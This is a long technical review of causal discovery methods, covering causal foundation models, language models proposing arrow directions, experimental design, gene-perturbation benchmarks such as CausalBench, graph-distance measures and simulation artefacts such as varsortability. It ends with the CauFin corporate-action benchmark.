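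A well-trained network approximates a Bayesian average over the simulator's systems. For example, two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.5 are consistent with an arrow in either direction. If the arrow runs from X to Y in 70% of the simulated systems that produce such data, the network will give that arrow a probability of 0.7, whether it receives a hundred records or a million. If all the simulated systems are linear with uniform noise, the network can learn the asymmetry that LiNGAM uses, and will apply it even to data where it doesn't hold. If the simulator never includes a hidden common cause, the network cannot represent one between storks and births.

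Stith and colleagues cite a proof that the estimates of one such model, CausalPFN, approach the true effects with more data only if those effects are identifiable among the systems in the simulator. They also cite evidence that some causal foundation models are biased because their simulators mostly produced weak confounding.

Stith and colleagues compared three of these models with conventional methods on two data sets based on a study of job training. The outcomes were simulated using only recorded variables, so the true effects were known and there was no hidden confounding. The table gives the error in the estimated average effect as a fraction of the true effect.

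| Method | Error, 16,177 records | Error, 2,675 records | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.17 | 0.24 | 18 seconds |
| Do-PFN | 0.88 | 0.89 | 115 seconds |
| CausalFM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 31 seconds |
| Separate outcome models for treated and untreated | 0.28 | 0.04 | 30 minutes |
| Weighting by the probability of treatment | 0.15 | 0.08 | not given |

CausalPFN was about as accurate as the better conventional methods. The other two underestimated the effect so much that their estimates were close to zero. If the true effect had been $1,000, Do-PFN would have estimated about $120. Both CausalPFN's simulator and the benchmark exclude hidden confounding, so this result does not show how accurate CausalPFN would be when a common cause is unmeasured. The difference in speed is partly due to the time Stith and colleagues allowed for tuning, which made up nearly all of the 30 minutes.

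*TabPFN* is a related network, trained to fill in one column of a table from the others. Its training tables come from structural causal models, but it is not trained to output a graph. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) froze its weights and trained a second network to predict the causal graph from its internal activity. On 500 simulated data sets, the two networks together ranked possible arrows almost as well as AVICI and better than three conventional algorithms. Their precision fell as the number of variables grew from 5 to 20.

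The pretrained weights worked better than random ones, so TabPFN's activity contains some information useful for finding arrows. It is less clear how much, because the second network was trained on known graphs, and that network's design mattered about as much as the weights. Half the records in each test set also came from interventions and were labelled that way, so the experiment does not show that TabPFN can orient arrows from observational data alone.

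Several networks released in 2026 are meant to work on any table of data. One of them, FoundCause, also estimates the probability that two variables share a hidden cause. Others accept outside knowledge, and Stith and colleagues report sizeable gains when users could specify some of each variable's ancestors.

### Language models as a source of arrows

A language model can also suggest a direction from only the names of two variables. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT-4 gave the right direction for 97% of the cause-effect pairs, far more than any method that used the measurements.

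The pairs and their answers had been on the web for years, so the model might have seen them in training. *Causal Parrots* (2023) argues that high accuracy on these pairs doesn't show that a model can infer causes, and adds that the creators of the collection never guaranteed that all its answers were correct. A score inflated by memorized answers is a poor guide to how the model will do on variables nobody has written about, which matters even to an analyst who only wants the right arrow and doesn't care how the model finds it.

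Srivastava and colleagues found clear signs of memorisation in standard benchmark graphs. Given only the name of the Alarm network, a language model listed all 37 of its variables, which medical knowledge alone could not have supplied. The model scored zero on the same test for four graphs published after its training data ended. They then compared methods on these new graphs using F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that combines the share of true arrows found with the share of reported arrows that are right.

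| Graph | Variables | PC alone | Language model alone | PC with language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, respiratory | 11 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Swedish bus delays | 11 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19, complications | 63 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The language model had scored 0.93 on Asia, an old benchmark of similar size to the first three. The combined method started from the model's graph, prevented PC from deleting any edges in that graph, and let PC add and orient the rest. It did best on all four graphs, though every method failed on the largest one.

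Not every check has found memorisation, and the risk seems to depend on how famous the graph is. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that models could recall many variable names from a well-known protein network but few from five other benchmarks. *DMCD* (2026) found no evidence that memorised graphs explained its own results.

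Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, disguised the variable names instead, for example by changing "asia" to "endemic_travel" in the Asia network. Across 26 networks, three inexpensive language models together found 60% of the true edges, compared with 80% for three algorithms that used 10,000 simulated records. But the models correctly oriented 96% of the edges they found, compared with 77% for the algorithms.

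Only 7% of the false arrows the models proposed were true arrows reversed. Another 31% joined a cause to an indirect effect, and 30% joined two effects of a common cause. This suggests using the data to decide which variables to join and the language model to decide the direction of each arrow.

Kitson and Constantinou averaged the probabilities from the algorithms and the language models. For example, if the algorithms give an arrow from X to Y a probability of 0.4, the reverse arrow 0.4 and no arrow 0.2, while the language models give 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, the averages are 0.625, 0.225 and 0.15, so the arrow runs from X to Y. A program then adds arrows in order of probability, skipping any that would close a loop. The combination had an average F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.66 for the algorithms alone and 0.57 for the language models alone, and it beat both on 22 of the 26 networks.

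There are reasons to be cautious about the 96%. Another language model that had seen the true graph wrote the disguised names and descriptions, and some networks remained recognisable. A later audit found no link between recognisability and the benefit of combining the sources, but it also relied on a language model. The reference graphs came from experts or published literature, so the figure measures agreement with people's beliefs about these systems. On the other hand, the clean simulated data favoured the algorithms, and stronger language models might do better.

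Results on famous graphs are harder to interpret. *CauScientist* (2026) used a language model to revise AVICI's output and raised the share of true arrows found on the Cancer network from 35% to 100%, but Srivastava and colleagues had found that a language model could reproduce all of that network's arrows from a list of its variables. On the larger Alarm network, the revision reduced wrong edges only from 19.4 to 17.8, while the language model alone made 61.8 errors.

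Language models help only if the variables have meaningful names. In *PRCD-MAP* (2026), their suggestions improved the graphs for air-quality and medical data, but the variables in a traffic data set were only numbered, so their names carried no meaning. Even with meaningful names, language models can make elementary mistakes. *Integrating Large Language Model for Improved Causal Discovery* (2023) found that some of GPT-4's false arrows ignored the order of events in time, which tiers would have prevented.

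Enough data can make a language model's suggestions irrelevant to some questions. *CausalGuard* (2026) estimated a treatment effect from 672 records and got the same result after replacing all 25 variable names with V1 to V25, because the data outweighed the suggestions. But where the equivalence class leaves an edge undirected, more records cannot correct a wrong suggestion about its direction unless the analyst makes a further assumption, such as non-Gaussian noise.

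## Settling arrows by experiment

Names, dates and the shape of the noise can suggest a direction, but an experiment can establish one. Take the two chains and the fork that share an equivalence class, with binary variables that copy their parent with errors in 10% of cases, as before. The three graphs predict different results when a researcher sets a variable to 1:

| Action | Result | A → B → C | A ← B ← C | A ← B → C |
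|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set B to 1 | Share with A = 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Set B to 1 | Share with C = 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Set A to 1 | Share with B = 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Set A to 1 | Share with C = 1 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Setting the value of B identifies the graph in one experiment. Setting the value of A identifies it only if the graph is A → B → C, and otherwise leaves two candidates.

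Experimenters usually set a variable, here B, by tossing a coin for each subject. Neither A nor C can influence the coin, and nothing influences both the coin and either of them. If C differs between subjects whose B was set to 1 and those whose B was set to 0, B must affect C.

Setting B by coin flip also cuts the arrow from A to B in the chain A → B → C. A and B become independent, just as they would be if no arrow joined them, so the researcher can tell that an arrow is there only from the earlier observational data.

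Randomising can also expose a cancellation. If coin tosses decided the dose in the earlier drug example, dose and symptoms would become correlated, revealing the drug's effect.

### How many experiments are enough

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, count the experiments needed to find a whole graph when there are no hidden common causes, feedback or selection. What an experiment reveals about a pair of variables depends on which of them the researcher sets:

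- Setting one variable of the pair shows whether it directly influences the other.
- Setting neither shows whether an arrow joins them, but not always which way it points.
- Setting both shows nothing about the pair.

To be sure of settling any arrow between two variables, a researcher needs one experiment that sets one of them but not the other, and a second that sets either neither of them or only the other. With N variables (at least three), setting N − 1 of them one at a time meets both requirements for every pair.

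Setting several variables at once, each by its own coin flip, takes far fewer experiments than setting them one at a time. For ten variables, one design numbers them from 0 to 9 in binary, as 0000 to 1001. The first experiment sets every variable whose first digit is 1, the second sets every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in some digit, so some experiment sets one variable of the pair without the other. No variable is numbered 1111, so each pair also gets the second test it needs. This design takes four experiments instead of nine. In general, the number of experiments required for N variables in the worst case is log₂(N), rounded down, plus 1.

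| Variables | One set at a time | Any number set at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 64 | 63 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 10 |

When a researcher can set only a limited number of variables at once, the number of experiments needed falls in between. With 64 variables and at most eight set at once, 19 experiments are enough.

These figures count experiments, not subjects. Eberhardt and colleagues assume that each experiment reveals every independence without error. They note that a few complicated experiments may cost more than many simple ones, and they conjecture that N single-variable experiments would still be enough if some common causes were hidden.

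### Choosing the next experiment

The worst case is a graph in which every pair is joined. Most graphs need fewer experiments, especially if the researcher uses each result to choose the next one. For example, a 50-variable chain without colliders has 50 graphs in its class, which differ only in the variable where the arrows start. Setting a variable near the middle shows which side the starting variable is on, which removes at least half the candidates. Repeating this on the remaining candidates finds the starting variable in at most five experiments, compared with the general bound of 49.

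Kevin Murphy, and independently Simon Tong and Daphne Koller, proposed a general rule in 2001. The researcher gives each candidate graph a probability and measures the remaining uncertainty by the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. The expected information from an experiment is

H(now) − Σ P(result) × H(after that result),

where the sum runs over the possible results. In the three-graph example, if all three are equally likely, H is 1.58 bits. Setting B removes all of it. Setting A has a one-third chance of identifying the graph and a two-thirds chance of leaving two equally likely graphs, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Its expected information is 1.58 − ⅔ × 1 = 0.92 bits.

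If setting B costs twice as much as setting A, setting A provides more information per unit of cost, though the researcher will probably need a second experiment. With few subjects, each experiment also provides less information than these figures indicate, because a noisy result only shifts the probabilities.

### Interventions that miss their target

This assumes the researcher can set exactly the intended variables. Suppose the true graph is A ← B ← C, and a drug meant to change B also changes C directly. A and C will both respond, and the researcher will conclude that the graph is the fork A ← B → C.

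Weak interventions need many more subjects, because halving an effect roughly quadruples the number needed to detect it. Rare interventions, including those not designed as experiments, can also provide too few cases. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) found that 40 of 71 types of corporate action in records of US companies were too rare to reliably detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation.

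People may also ignore their assignment. Suppose a trial offers a drug to half its patients, of whom only 60% take it, while the other half cannot get it. The willing patients are healthier. They recover with probability 0.8 on the drug and 0.7 without it, while the unwilling recover with probability 0.4. Everyone who took the drug recovers at a rate of 0.80, and everyone who did not at 0.53, so comparing the two groups makes the drug look almost three times as effective as it is. Health is again a confounder, because it affects both who takes the drug and who recovers.

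But the coin still determines who receives the offer. The recovery rate is 0.64 among patients with the offer and 0.58 among the rest. If the offer affects recovery only through the drug, the whole difference of 0.06 comes from the 60% who took it, so the effect on them is 0.06/0.6 = 0.10. The trial does not measure the effect on patients who refuse.

Many experiments are unethical, such as assigning people to smoke, and others cost too much. One alternative is to run experiments where they are cheap. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording described an example to Sandusky (2024) in *Racing for Cause*. His group injects current into the transistors of a simulated microprocessor thousands of times and trains a system on the results, to see whether the system can then infer causal relations without more training data.

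### CausalBench and the cost of a simple score

Cell biology is one of the few fields where researchers can set hundreds of variables separately. CRISPR interference lowers the activity of a chosen gene, and sequencing then measures the activity of other genes in each cell. Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2022), in *CausalBench*, turned two such data sets into a public test for programs that learn graphs:

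| Cell line | Cells | Cells without intervention | Genes targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| K562, from a leukaemia | 162,751 | 10,691 | 622 |
| RPE1, from the retina | 162,733 | 11,485 | 383 |

They kept only interventions with clear effects and discarded cells in which the targeted gene remained too active, so weak interventions are less of a problem here than in most screens.

Nobody knows the true graph, so the main scores are based on a fifth of the cells, which are withheld from the programs. For each arrow from gene A to gene B in a program's graph, the first score compares B's activity in cells where A was suppressed with its activity in untouched cells. The score is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, meaning the average amount by which values must move to turn one into the other, averaged over all arrows, and higher is better. The second score, the false omission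 rate, is based on a sample of pairs for which the graph has no path from A to B. It measures how often suppressing A changed B anyway, so lower is better.

In the first round of tests, methods given the intervention data did no better than methods without it. Entrants in a 2023 contest then tried to write programs that made better use of that data. The table shows results for K562 from *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2025). The last column is the F1 score against databases of known gene and protein interactions.

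| Method | Uses interventions | Mean Wasserstein distance | False omission rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Difference, top 5,000 pairs | Yes | 0.442 | 0.134 | 0.168 |
| Guanlab, top 5,000 pairs | Yes | 0.386 | 0.142 | 0.223 |
| SparseRC | Yes | 0.355 | 0.173 | 0.046 |
| GIES | Yes | 0.155 | 0.182 | 0.023 |
| GES | No | 0.160 | 0.185 | 0.013 |
| PC | No | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.022 |
| GRNBoost | No | 0.132 | 0.122 | 0.175 |

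The first three came from the contest. GIES is a version of GES that uses interventions, but they barely improved its results. GRNBoost joins genes that predict each other well and uses no causal theory.

*The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023) describes Mean Difference as a program that calculates how much suppressing each gene changes the average activity of every other gene, and returns the pairs with the largest changes. It is hardly a graph-learning method, because it does not separate direct effects from indirect ones. In a chain A → B → C, it will add an arrow from A to C if the indirect effect is large enough. The score does not penalise this, because suppressing A does change C. Also, a difference in means can never exceed the Wasserstein distance, so the pairs with the largest differences are almost certain to score well.

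The database comparison is not fully independent either, because the benchmark drops known interactions that produce no detectable change in its own data. The contest therefore showed that interventions help a program find which genes respond to which, but not that they help it find direct arrows.

SparseRC is designed to separate direct from indirect effects. It adapts NOTEARS by removing the arrows into each suppressed gene, and assumes that outside influences directly affect only a few genes in each cell. When the data included interventions on only a quarter of the genes, SparseRC's first score fell from 0.355 to 0.321, while Mean Difference's (using its top 1,000 pairs) fell from 0.590 to 0.458. Mean Difference cannot propose an arrow out of a gene that was never suppressed.

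The older methods' assumptions also did not hold. Genes regulate each other in loops, many genes are missing from the data, and several programs could handle the problem only in pieces, so genes in one piece became hidden causes of genes in another.

Simulations with known graphs help separate these explanations. *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026) simulated networks of ten genes, suppressed each gene in turn, and scored the results with a version of F1 that gives more weight to avoiding false arrows. AVICI scored 0.92 and DCDI, a neural-network method designed for interventions, scored 0.90. Mean Difference scored 0.80, with false arrows where effects were indirect, and GRNBoost2 scored 0.53. So interventions help recover direct arrows when the network is small and measurements are clean. With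 40 genes and realistic measurement noise, Mean Difference did best.

On a real screen of melanoma cells, most methods scored close to chance. When Sprengel and Velten used all 221 suppressed genes, no two methods shared more than 4.8% of their arrows. Mean Difference again scored highest, but the scoring again gave credit for indirect effects as well as direct ones.

### Predicting experiments nobody has run

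The roughly 20,000 human genes form some 200 million pairs, far too many to test. Several groups have instead trained neural networks to predict the results, often starting from models pretrained on measurements of millions of undisturbed cells. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven such models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*.

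In the first test, experimenters had activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other half. The simplest serious baseline adds the separate effects of the two genes. If activating one gene raises a third gene's activity by 1 and activating another raises it by 0.5, this baseline predicts a rise of 1.5 for the pair. All seven models had larger errors than the additive baseline. They were also no better than a baseline that always predicts no change at finding cases where the combined effect differed from the sum.

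The second test concerned single genes absent from the training data. None of the models consistently beat a linear model, or even the average result over all the training interventions. The best predictions came from a linear model that had learned from interventions in another cell line. Pretraining on undisturbed cells helped only a little, as one would expect if observational data contain little information about the effects of interventions.

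The scoring may be part of the problem. Suppose an intervention changes 10 of 1,000 genes by one unit each. A prediction of no change has a total squared error of 10. A model that gets those ten genes exactly right but is off by 0.15 on each of the other 990 has an error of about 22, so it ranks lower. *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) identifies a second distortion. If all treated cells differ from untreated ones in the same way, predicting the average treated cell looks accurate for every gene.

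Miller and colleagues developed this into a reply, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. They tested 13 measures on 14 data sets to see whether each clearly separates a near-ideal prediction from an uninformative one. Common measures such as squared error often failed. On measures that passed, which rank predictions or give more weight to some genes, deep models beat the average, the no-change prediction and the linear model, but they beat the sum of separate effects only in some cases. The journal version, published in 2026, changed "do outperform" in the title to "can outperform".

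The reply weakens the conclusion about unseen single genes more than the one about pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had already repeated the pair test using only the genes that changed most, and adding the separate effects still gave the best predictions. In *A Systematic Comparison of Single-Cell Perturbation Response Prediction Models*, which covers nine models and 17 data sets, pretrained models frequently beat simpler ones, but their predictions tend towards the population average.

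Two papers test whether predicted interventions can stand in for real ones when finding arrows. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* reports that filling in missing interventions with a model's predictions lowered the false omission rate of the best CausalBench methods, but that rate does not penalise extra arrows. Alwani and Wang, in *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, passed the predictions of four models to four causal discovery algorithms and concluded that exaggerated effects made the recovered networks worse.

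### Machines that choose and run experiments

Using such predictions to choose the next real experiment is less risky. The model must rank interventions correctly, but its predicted values can be somewhat off. *Gradient-aware modeling advances AI-driven prediction of genetic perturbation effects* (Zhu and Jerby, 2025) proposes scoring models by such rankings because the usual measures can make trivial models look useful. Chevalley and colleagues expect that programs would need fewer interventions if they could choose which genes to suppress, instead of relying on random selections as in CausalBench.

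In 2004, Ross King and colleagues used a laboratory robot to automate the cycle of forming and testing hypotheses. Its software generated hypotheses about which yeast genes carry out which steps in making certain amino acids. It then chose a growth experiment on yeast with one gene deleted, had the robot run it, discarded the hypotheses that the result contradicted, and repeated the process. The software chose each experiment based on its price and how well it would divide the remaining hypotheses. This method cost about a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random. The pathway was already well understood, which let the researchers check the answers but also kept the list of possible hypotheses short.

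## Judging whether a learned graph is right

When researchers know the true graph, they can score a learned one by counting its mistakes. The structural Hamming distance, or SHD, is the number of pairs of variables whose edge differs between the two graphs. A missing arrow, an extra arrow and a reversed arrow each count as one.

But people usually want a graph in order to predict effects, and for that purpose some wrong edges matter much more than others. Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald (2024), in *Adjustment Identification Distance*, proposed counting wrong conclusions about effects instead. One version of their distance, or AID, works as follows for each ordered pair of variables A and B:

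1. Use the learned graph to choose a formula for the effect of A on B. If no chain of arrows leads from A to B, the effect is zero. Otherwise, adjust for all of A's ancestors.
2. Check whether this formula is correct in every distribution that the true graph allows.
3. If it is not, add one to the distance.

The grill's four variables form 12 ordered pairs. The true graph is gas level → flame ← igniter with flame → meat, and the table compares it with four wrong graphs:

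| Mistake in the learned graph | SHD | Wrong effects (AID), out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra arrow gas level → meat | 1 | 0 |
| Extra arrows gas level → igniter, gas level → meat and igniter → meat | 3 | 0 |
| Missing arrow gas level → flame | 1 | 2 |
| Flame → meat reversed | 1 | 4 |

The graph in the last row is the one the PC algorithm returned earlier after one wrong test. An analyst who relied on it would conclude that the gas level, the igniter and the flame have no effect on the meat, and that the meat affects the flame. The graph with three extra arrows has the larger SHD but leads to no mistakes about effects, because adjusting for a harmless extra variable still gives the right answer given enough data.

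For the same reason, AID can be too lenient. If ten variables are all independent and a program joins every pair, the SHD is 45, the highest possible, while the AID is 0. The analyst could estimate every effect correctly from this graph, but would need far more data than necessary to find that they are all zero.

AID also depends on how the analyst would use the graph. Peters and Bühlmann (2013) introduced an older measure in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, which assumes that the analyst adjusts only for the parents of A. They show that a single wrong edge can then lead to errors in up to 2(p − 1) effects among p variables, which is 98 of the 2,450 effects in a 50-variable graph. Suppose the true graph has ten ordered variables, each with an edge to every later one, and a program returns only the edges from each variable to the next. Adjusting for parents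 gets 64 of the 90 effects wrong, while adjusting for ancestors gets none wrong because the chain has the right order.

Which program ranks higher can depend on the measure. Kugler and colleagues compared FLOP, which searches for the best-scoring equivalence class, with DirectLiNGAM, which orders variables using the non-Gaussian shape of their noise. On fairly dense random graphs with 50 variables, FLOP did better on SHD, but DirectLiNGAM did better on AID.

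### Simulated data that reveal the causal order

Researchers rarely know the true graph of a real system, so they mostly test graph-learning programs on simulated data. A typical simulator draws a random graph, gives each arrow a random weight and adds independent noise to each variable. An effect therefore varies with its causes and with its own noise. In a chain where every weight and every noise variance is 1, the variables have variances 1, 2, 3 and so on, so sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order.

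*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) measured how common this pattern is using varsortability, the share of directed paths that end at a variable with a larger variance than the one they start from. A value of 1 means that sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in standard linear simulations, with weights between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value, and above 0.71 in common nonlinear ones.

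A deliberately crude program matched NOTEARS. It sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it, keeping only the useful predictors. Both programs did badly on standardised data, in which every variable has a variance of 1. Differences in variance may therefore explain much of the early success of NOTEARS, which minimises squared error and reduces that error most by drawing arrows into variables with large variances.

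Yi and colleagues found the same collapse on ten-variable graphs. The table gives average SHD and, in the last two columns, the number of wrong effects out of 90 when adjusting for parents:

| Method | SHD, raw data | SHD, standardised | Wrong effects, raw data | Wrong effects, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS | 1.5 | 18.0 | 1.8 | 60.5 |
| Sorting by variance | 11.2 | 30.7 | 8.4 | 54.5 |
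| PC | 12.4 | 12.4 | 40.9 | 40.9 |
| Random graph | 25.6 | 26.7 | 57.9 | 64.0 |

NOTEARS clearly beat variance sorting on the raw data, so it did more than sort variables by their variance. But every noise term in this simulation had the same variance, and in that case minimising squared error finds the true graph if there are enough data. That advantage also depends on the original units, and it disappeared when the variables were rescaled.

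Standardised data can still contain clues to the causal order. In the chain with variances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlations between neighbours are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87. They rise along the causal order because each variable's own noise accounts for a smaller share of its variance, and standardising leaves them unchanged because correlations do not depend on units. A program can therefore guess the chain's direction better than chance, although independence tests cannot distinguish the chain from its reverse.

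Even the shape of a random graph can reveal the causal order. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) defines a variable's relatives as all the descendants of its ancestors, counting each variable as its own ancestor and descendant. Under faithfulness, these are the variables it is statistically dependent on when we condition on nothing. A variable has all the relatives of its causes and sometimes more, so the number of relatives never falls along an arrow. In the grill, the gas level and the igniter have three relatives each, while the flame and the meat have four.

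Counting a variable's relatives only requires counting its correlations, so rescaling the variables doesn't change the count. Reisach and colleagues built a program that sorts variables by this count. On random graphs with one or two arrows per variable, which are very common in published tests, the program performed nearly as well as FLOP in several types of simulation, including one designed to remove the variance pattern.

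They also scored how well the count orders the arrows in graphs from applications, with 0.5 again meaning no better than guessing. A protein-signalling network scored 0.50, the Alarm network 0.86, and a model of a complete industrial production line 0.96. Random test graphs are therefore not always easier than real ones in this respect, but tests that use only high-scoring graphs are a poor guide to systems like the protein network.

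### Random graphs against chains

If the number of relatives rises along every arrow, the graph is the only member of its equivalence class. This helps explain why the random graphs in many tests have such small classes. When classes are this small, a program that finds the right class gets nearly all the arrows right, even if it cannot tell which member of the class is correct.

Kugler and colleagues compared DirectLiNGAM and FLOP on simulated linear systems with 50 variables and 1,000 records. The noise had a shape between Gaussian and the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution, so DirectLiNGAM's assumptions held. FLOP returns only a class of graphs, so they picked one member at random. FLOP still had the lower SHD on random graphs with an average of four parents per variable, because its few random choices raised the SHD less than DirectLiNGAM's estimation errors did.

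On chains without colliders, the result reversed. FLOP found which variables to join, but the arrow directions came from a random choice among the 50 graphs in the equivalence class. If we pick both the true starting variable and the guessed one at random, about 17 of the 49 arrows point the wrong way on average. DirectLiNGAM could use the noise to orient the arrows and did better.

Other settings also changed the ranking. FLOP got worse quickly as the graphs became denser, while DirectLiNGAM stayed fairly stable. DirectLiNGAM failed as the noise became close to Gaussian, but FLOP was unaffected. Stronger arrows helped the program that sorts by variance. An author could make any of the three look good by choosing favourable settings, or could do so unintentionally by copying the settings of an earlier paper.

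One response is to design simulators without such clues. Some standardise each variable as they generate it, so variance cannot build up along the graph. But Kugler and colleagues point out that this also weakens the arrows. Weak arrows bring the data closer to violating faithfulness, which puts methods that rely on it at a disadvantage. Kugler and colleagues conjecture that every attempt to remove one artefact will introduce another, because any restriction on the simulated systems suits some programs better than others.

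The evidence for this conjecture is limited, since FLOP did only slightly worse on the standardised systems. Their practical advice, which does not depend on the conjecture, is that researchers should present a simulation's settings as assumptions about the world and vary them gradually until each method fails. They also question whether variance patterns are always artefacts, citing evidence that some real data have them. However, Reisach and colleagues measured a varsortability of only 0.57 in the protein data in 2021.

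### Real systems with known structure

A few real systems come with a graph that researchers already know, at least approximately:

- In the protein-signalling data, the accepted arrows come from earlier biology. Neither the programs that exploit variance nor the others did consistently better on these data in the 2021 tests.
- In a river network, water flows downstream, so the map shows which measuring stations can influence which.
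- In industrial plants, engineers know how the process works because they designed it.
- Climate models supply realistic data from equations that researchers can inspect. In a 2019 contest based partly on such data, ordinary regression on the raw values beat causal discovery algorithms, because the size of a coefficient was a good sign of a real link.

Physical test rigs make the reference graph more trustworthy. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two computer-controlled devices that measure and manipulate many variables of a well-understood physical system. One is the light tunnel on which three methods for learning variables from images failed. The builders checked each device's causal model with experiments, so its arrows have direct evidence behind them, whereas the accepted protein network could contain wrong arrows or lack real ones.

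These systems test whether a program can handle real noise and equations. But Jonnalagedda and colleagues observe that the established benchmarks of this kind have continuous variables, frequent measurements and mechanisms that stay the same over time. Records from hospitals and businesses often lack all three.

### CauFin: corporate actions and company accounts

Jonnalagedda and colleagues built the CauFin benchmark to test causal discovery on less convenient data. It covers 2,901 US public companies over 31 quarters, from 2018 to 2025. The possible causes are 71 types of corporate action that companies must report to the regulator, such as taking on debt or replacing a director. The possible effects are 11 items in the companies' accounts, such as revenue and current assets.

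Three annotators who had not seen the data judged whether each action directly affects each item. After an expert helped settle their disagreements, 222 action-item pairs were labeled direct, 429 not direct and 130 uncertain. The benchmark leaves out the uncertain pairs and scores only the other 651.

The main score is the probability that, for a given action, a program ranks an item the action affects directly above one it doesn't affect directly. Random guessing gives 0.5. Pooling all the actions would be misleading, because common actions produce stronger statistical evidence whether or not their effects are direct.

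The table also gives two corrected scores. For the first, the "excess", the researchers shifted each company's actions in time by at least five quarters, reran the method and subtracted the new score from the original. The second, in the last column, compares different actions on the same item.

| Method | Within action | Excess | Within item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-correlation | 0.824 | 0.237 | 0.643 |
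| LiNGAM for repeated measurements | 0.700 | 0.057 | 0.506 |
| PCMCI+, a relative of PC for time series | 0.650 | 0.091 | 0.548 |
| Average change after an action | 0.646 | 0.111 | 0.571 |
| Linear Granger test | 0.620 | 0.069 | 0.579 |
| NTS-NOTEARS | 0.575 | 0.052 | 0.380 |
| MiTCD, a neural Granger method | 0.541 | 0.000 | 0.482 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.528 | 0.032 | 0.501 |

Cross-correlation and the average change are simple baselines that handle one pair of variables at a time. The other six are discovery methods, including two versions of NOTEARS for time series and two Granger methods, which test whether past values of one variable help predict another. None of the six scored as well as cross-correlation. The researchers used the labels to choose each method's best settings, so the scores are upper limits for the settings they tried. PCMCI+ was too slow for a full search, so they ran it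 with one main configuration.

The 0.824 is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that ignores the company data scores 0.860. The rule ranks each item by how often the annotators called it a direct effect of other actions. For example, they called other comprehensive income a direct effect in only 2 of 66 pairs, so a program that always ranks it last will usually be right.

The corrected scores remove most of this advantage. Cross-correlation still ranks first on both, but its lead within items is small and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Its excess of 0.237 suggests that the data contain some information about the labels. A simple comparison of companies that took an action with those that did not also suggests this. It scored 0.658, higher than any of thousands of reruns on scrambled data.

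Rare actions explain part of the poor performance. An action must occur about 752 times to give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. Forty types of action occurred less often than that, and they account for 132 of the 222 direct pairs. The simple comparison detected 31% of the direct pairs in the quarter with the rarest actions and 80% in the quarter with the most common ones.

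More data of the same kind might not be enough, though. If the expert graph is right and no common causes are missing, an action that does not directly affect an item should be independent of it once the item's direct causes are held fixed. Jonnalagedda and colleagues took those causes from the expert graph, so their test did not have to find them, which is the hardest part of discovery. Holding the causes fixed lowered the score from 0.647 to 0.533 for items that measure flows, such as revenue. Depending on how the researchers prepared the data, 64% to 83% of the associations detected for pairs labelled not direct remained.

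These associations could come from hidden common causes, arrows missing from the expert graph, or tests that do not suit the data. The labels are imperfect. All three annotators agreed on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs, and a pair counts as direct if accountants can see a mechanism, however small its effect. But an analysis of the disagreements suggested that only about 6 to 13 of the 148 associations detected among pairs labeled not direct were direct effects.

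CauFin shows that on data like these, a more complicated method can agree less with experts than a correlation does. Nobody knows the true graph, so this does not show that the discovery methods would fail against it. The results cover only one set of companies, all of which existed throughout the period.

### Checks before and after discovery

Many of CauFin's problems were visible in the data before any discovery program ran. The table lists five properties that an analyst can measure in any set of records with rare, dated interventions:

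| Problem | What to measure | Value in CauFin | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | Share of a variable's sum of squares from the top 1% of rows | 27% to 76%, even after trimming | Repeat without those rows, or use ranks |
| Slow change | How closely each value follows the previous one | Coefficient of 0.83 to 0.93 for 5 of 11 items | Analyse changes as well as levels |
| Overlapping variables | Share of each variable's variance that the others explain | Up to 83% | Drop or combine variables |
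| Rare interventions | How often a simple test finds an artificial effect added to the data | Below 80% for 40 of 71 actions | Pool or drop the rarest |
| Simultaneous interventions | How often another intervention occurs in the same period | 89% of the time for the median action | Merge them or test them together |

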